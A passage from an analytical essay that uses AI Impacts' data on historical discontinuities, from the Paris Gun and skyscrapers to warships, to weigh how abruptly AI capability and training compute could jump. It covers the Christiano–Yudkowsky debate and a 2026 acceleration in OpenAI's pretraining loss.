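The group also separated products, which people use, from technical quantities, such as a lamp's brightness, and from whole industries and societies. The table combines the two classifications.

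| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities | Per trend | Large ones per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The 22 trends that are not product features had 0.7 discontinuities each on average.

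A plausible reason for this pattern is that a builder can greatly improve one feature by giving up others, and a measure of overall performance includes what the builder gave up. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in 1918, sent shells about 42 kilometres up and was 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building until someone wanted to frighten Parisians.

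Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per unit of weight. But AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on cost was weak.

The numbers behind the pattern are small. Discontinuities appeared in 13 of 16 product features and 2 of 6 performance measures, but a split at least that uneven would arise about 5 percent of the time even if the type of measure made no difference. None of the three value proxies had a discontinuity, but Grace notes that they were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed one. People had also suggested many of the trends because they expected jumps in them, and a jump in size is easy to notice.

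Part of the difference may come from the choice of curve. AI Impacts treated ten trends as linear at some dates and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. Trends it treated as having one shape throughout were about half as likely to have any. The height and ship series were both among the ten.

### How much the overlapping series matter

Four of the product-feature trends are height series that share many structures. Together they contain 25 discontinuities from only 13 structures. The Empire State Building counts four times, and the Pyramid of Djoser, the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa count three times each. The two warship series add another 17 discontinuities from 11 ships. These six overlapping series therefore account for 42 of the 88 discontinuities in the sample.

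The overlap inflates the total much more than the average, because each extra series adds to the number of trends as well as to the number of jumps. If one height series with the average number of jumps replaces all four, the figure for product features falls only slightly:

(73 − 25 + 6.25) / 13 = 4.2 per trend

Leaving out all the height and warship series reduces the figure to 3.1, still more than four times the 0.7 for other measures. But the overlap weakens the statistical evidence. With one height series instead of four, the chance of a split this uneven between features and performance rises from about 5 to about 9 percent.

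### From towers to AI

If jumps cluster in features, a sudden record for the largest AI model is weak evidence about whether AI ability will jump. Both AI measures in AI Impacts' sample tracked performance, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on just two earlier years of results.

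The opposing argument is that one developer willing to spend far more than its rivals could set a record for AI ability as well as size, much as Brunel's backers raised the record for the size of ships. Larger training runs have usually produced more capable models, whereas extra height did little for the tenants of a record skyscraper.

How much ability rises depends on the returns to size. In the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a model's prediction error, or loss, falls in proportion to training compute to the power of 0.05. A training run six times as large as any before it, which is roughly the Great Eastern's lead in tonnage, would reduce the loss by about 9 percent:

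6^(−0.05) = 0.91

A 9 percent reduction can matter a great deal, because a small improvement in prediction can bring new abilities. But the sixfold jump in size does not improve anything users care about by the same factor.

The other difference is how fast the record grows. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so even a huge jump puts a developer only slightly ahead of the trend. At 4.5 times a year, a sixfold jump equals about 14 months of growth, and a jump like the Eiffel Tower's equals less than five. A developer would have to multiply the record by about 3.4 million to get ten years ahead. AI could therefore change abruptly, in the ordinary sense of the word, without a discontinuity as AI Impacts defines one. A 14-month lead would not matter for a tower, but it could be decisive in an industry that changes this fast.

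### Christiano and Yudkowsky on investment and prototypes

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated in writing how abruptly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected AI to become useful in small steps. Yudkowsky, who had warned about the dangers of AI for two decades, thought a single project could leap ahead with little warning.

Christiano argued that it is easier to improve something on which people have spent little, because the cheap improvements are still available. He used this to explain AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Earlier Go programs had mostly been the work of individuals or small teams, so a large laboratory could make rapid progress. He expected developers to have invested trillions of dollars in AI before it could transform the world, which would leave no such easy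 gains.

Yudkowsky replied that heavy spending on a field does not mean anyone is spending on the right part of it. Companies were investing billions in software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of similar size, with similar hardware, was trying to build such a system. Its competitors were small groups working on "prestige-earning gameplayers". The Wright brothers' aeroplane likewise accounted for a tiny share of world spending on transport. In his view, technology very often advances "in places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

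Christiano asked for precedents in which a strange prototype went straight from being useless to having a large effect. He argued that a slightly worse version would normally come earlier and already be valuable. For example, if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier another should have been able to do it in a month.

Yudkowsky answered that a system with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect. A nuclear pile just below the critical point produces very little power, but just above that point the reaction keeps growing.

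Size records give Christiano some support. Once many tanker owners were competing to carry oil cheaply, the record grew by 11 percent a year without a jump of ten years. The largest jumps came from projects with few or no competitors of similar scale, such as Djoser's pyramid and the Great Eastern. But the Burj Khalifa beat the previous record by 63 percent in a busy industry with experienced rivals. Christiano could reply that most developers were maximising profit, not height, so little of the industry's money was going into the record. That is reasonable, but his argument then depends on investment in the particular quality that jumps, which is close to Yudkowsky's point.

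The Smith-Putnam wind turbine of 1941 was about 41 years ahead in capacity, yet the industry later grew from small Danish turbines. So a prototype can be far ahead in size and still have almost no effect. This counts against treating every record-breaking prototype as a breakthrough, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky. He was thinking of machines that start to work in a new way once they pass a threshold, and a tower doesn't do that when it is built 5 percent taller.

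Grace's study contains a better example of a threshold. Aircraft speed and range grew steadily from 1903, but aircraft could not compete for the record Atlantic crossing until one could fly the whole way. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so for a large newspaper prize, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The crossing record jumped although aircraft had improved gradually. Someone could have foreseen the jump by following aircraft range, as Christiano would expect, but not by watching only ships.

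Christiano also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. One-off size records came from increases of this kind, when a king, a company or a government put far more into one object than anyone had before.

Another disagreement concerns what to measure. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, says the main question is whether AI improves because existing systems progress along their own curves or because new systems appear on steeper ones. Grace replies that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the one before it.

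HMS Warrior shows why Soares's question matters. Its jump was far smaller than the Great Eastern's, but it was a new kind of warship, and later ships of that kind kept getting bigger. Other liners stayed close to their earlier size trend after the Great Eastern. The size of the first jump is therefore a poor guide to whether a new kind of AI system will improve faster than the old kind.

### Size records within AI

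AI also has size records. One measure of a neural network's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. In January 2017 Google researchers described a language model with up to 137 billion parameters, though it used only a small part of them for any one word. OpenAI's GPT-3 passed that number in 2020 with 175 billion, all of which it used for every word. About a month later Google described a model with 600 billion, though it too left most of them unused at any moment.

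Parameters that sit idle are a little like the empty spire of a skyscraper, since they add more to the record than to the work done. They still have a use, because the model uses different parts for different words. But the parameter count is a feature, not a measure of performance. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla performed better with about the same amount of computation.

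Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a better measure of the size of a project. The table gives rounded estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of training runs.

| Date | System | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| September 2016 | Google's translation system | 7 × 10²¹ |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 3.4 × 10²³ |
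| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It used almost fifty times as much compute as Google's translation system had a year earlier. Epoch AI treats AlphaGo Zero and its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Master, as outliers when it fits a trend to the largest training runs.

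Without AlphaGo Master, which came from the same project, the calculation of AlphaGo Zero's lead, and so of its predicted standing time, is:

prior rate = ln(7 × 10²¹ / 4.7 × 10¹⁷) / 4 = 2.40 a year

years ahead = ln(3.4 × 10²³ / 7 × 10²¹) / 2.40 − 1.1 = 0.5

The largest training runs had been growing about elevenfold a year since AlexNet, so a jump of almost fifty times put AlphaGo Zero only six months ahead of that trend. Measured against the slower long-run growth of four to five times a year, it was 1.3 to 1.7 years ahead.

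AlphaGo Zero's record stood for about four years, longer than predicted. GPT-3 came just short of it, and larger language models passed it in the second half of 2021. But the difference between GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero is well within the error of such estimates. OpenAI's earlier estimate for AlphaGo Zero was about half as high, and by that estimate GPT-3 broke the record after 2.6 years, still longer than predicted.

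Growth after the record also shows that AlphaGo Zero was a one-off in compute, although its method of learning by self-play remained influential. Without the Go programs, the largest training runs grew about 2.8-fold a year between Google's translation system and GPT-3, compared with elevenfold a year before that. The elevenfold growth could not have lasted, because it began with AlexNet, which researchers could train on two graphics cards, and ended with a system trained in a large company's data centres. These numbers fit Christiano's account of AlphaGo well.

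xAI's Grok 4 set a record for training compute, but it wasn't a jump above the earlier trend. It was the largest training run of 2025 with a public estimate, using about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, released 28 months earlier. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the record had grown about 4.5-fold a year, a rate that would have reached Grok 4's size about three months sooner.

The companies behind the strongest models of 2026 have published little about how large those models are. Anthropic's Mythos models are a partial exception, because they form a new family larger than its earlier flagship, Opus. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, graphed capability scores for Anthropic's models and rejected the idea that Mythos brought only a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump fits the scores well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as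 steep afterwards. This suggests a larger model and faster progress at the same time, but one new family provides few data points for separating the two effects.

### A change in slope at OpenAI

The clearest recent candidate for a change in trend is in the loss of language models. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss is its average prediction error on text it has not seen. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

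In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes perplexity as a shared basis for safety standards and reports the company's measurements of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the break and at a rate of about 14 percent a year after it.

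By November 2026 the new rate had lasted about nine months. The gain over the old trend is:

(7.1 − 1) × 0.75 = 4.6 years

OpenAI spread this gain over several models. If a new model comes out every three months, each is only about 1.5 years ahead of what the old rate would predict from the previous one. The acceleration could continue for years without producing a ten-year discontinuity, so a search for large single jumps would miss it.

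The acceleration came from a much faster increase in OpenAI's compute, better methods, or both. Under a power law, each doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the previous doubling did, so steady growth in compute should make the line flatten.

Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this account, the company solved its problems, applied all the delayed improvements at once and then used computing capacity it already had. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

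A rough calculation shows that a backlog could be large enough. Suppose the fall in loss over the four years before the break all happened in two of them, and nothing improved in the other two:

normal rate = 0.022 × 4 / 2 = 0.044 a year

two missed years plus nine ordinary months = 0.044 × 2.75 = 0.121

fall at the new rate over nine months = 0.156 × 0.75 = 0.117

The match is close, but it assumes a complete two-year halt, which is the assumption most favourable to gw. If models improved somewhat in those years, a backlog explains only part of the acceleration. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes OpenAI's data as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, but that claim is true on either account.

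A similar dispute arose over an earlier acceleration in the length of tasks that AI systems could complete. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, until it matched the scale of pretraining. If growth then returned to its old rate, the episode would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

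### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss is a closer measure of performance than parameter count, but it doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

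*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Ivanov, measured this effect. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for OpenAI's models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a sevenfold acceleration in loss would not mean a sevenfold acceleration in capability.

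Progress can also speed up on some broader measures and not on others. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of its four measures, at about the time developers began training models to reason at length. For the fourth, which is based on unusual programming tasks, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at these tasks and no outside tools, and developers had not concentrated on such conditions. A real change in trend can therefore be limited to the abilities that developers are trying to improve.

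### How to tell whether the acceleration lasts

The two explanations of OpenAI's data lead to different predictions for the next year. The table gives the total fall in loss between February 2026 and November 2027.

| What happens after November 2026 | Total fall in loss |
|---|---|
| The new rate continues | 0.27 |
| The backlog is used up, and the normal rate of 0.044 returns | 0.16 |
| The backlog is used up, and the old average of 0.022 returns | 0.14 |
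| For comparison, the old average throughout | 0.04 |

A total near 0.27 would be strong evidence of a lasting change in trend, and a total near 0.15 would favour a catch-up. The total from one model could be misleading in either direction, so the result would need to hold for several releases.

Other companies provide a second test, since a backlog at OpenAI should not affect their models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) includes the loss curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. The loss falls over time there too, but the test depends on whether and when the slope changes. A similar change in slope at several companies would suggest a shared cause, such as better training methods or AI systems that speed up research. It could also mean that they all bought much more computing power at once, so the companies would also need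 to publish how much compute they used for each model.

Compute figures would also help for OpenAI's own models. If loss fell only as much as expected from the extra compute, the new rate can last only while spending keeps accelerating. A larger fall would mean that methods improved, and we would then need to know whether they will keep improving. Tests on text other than OpenAI's code would show whether the models got better at prediction in general. Using code or web text made little difference in Ivanov's data, but his models were not the ones that produced the bend in OpenAI's trend.
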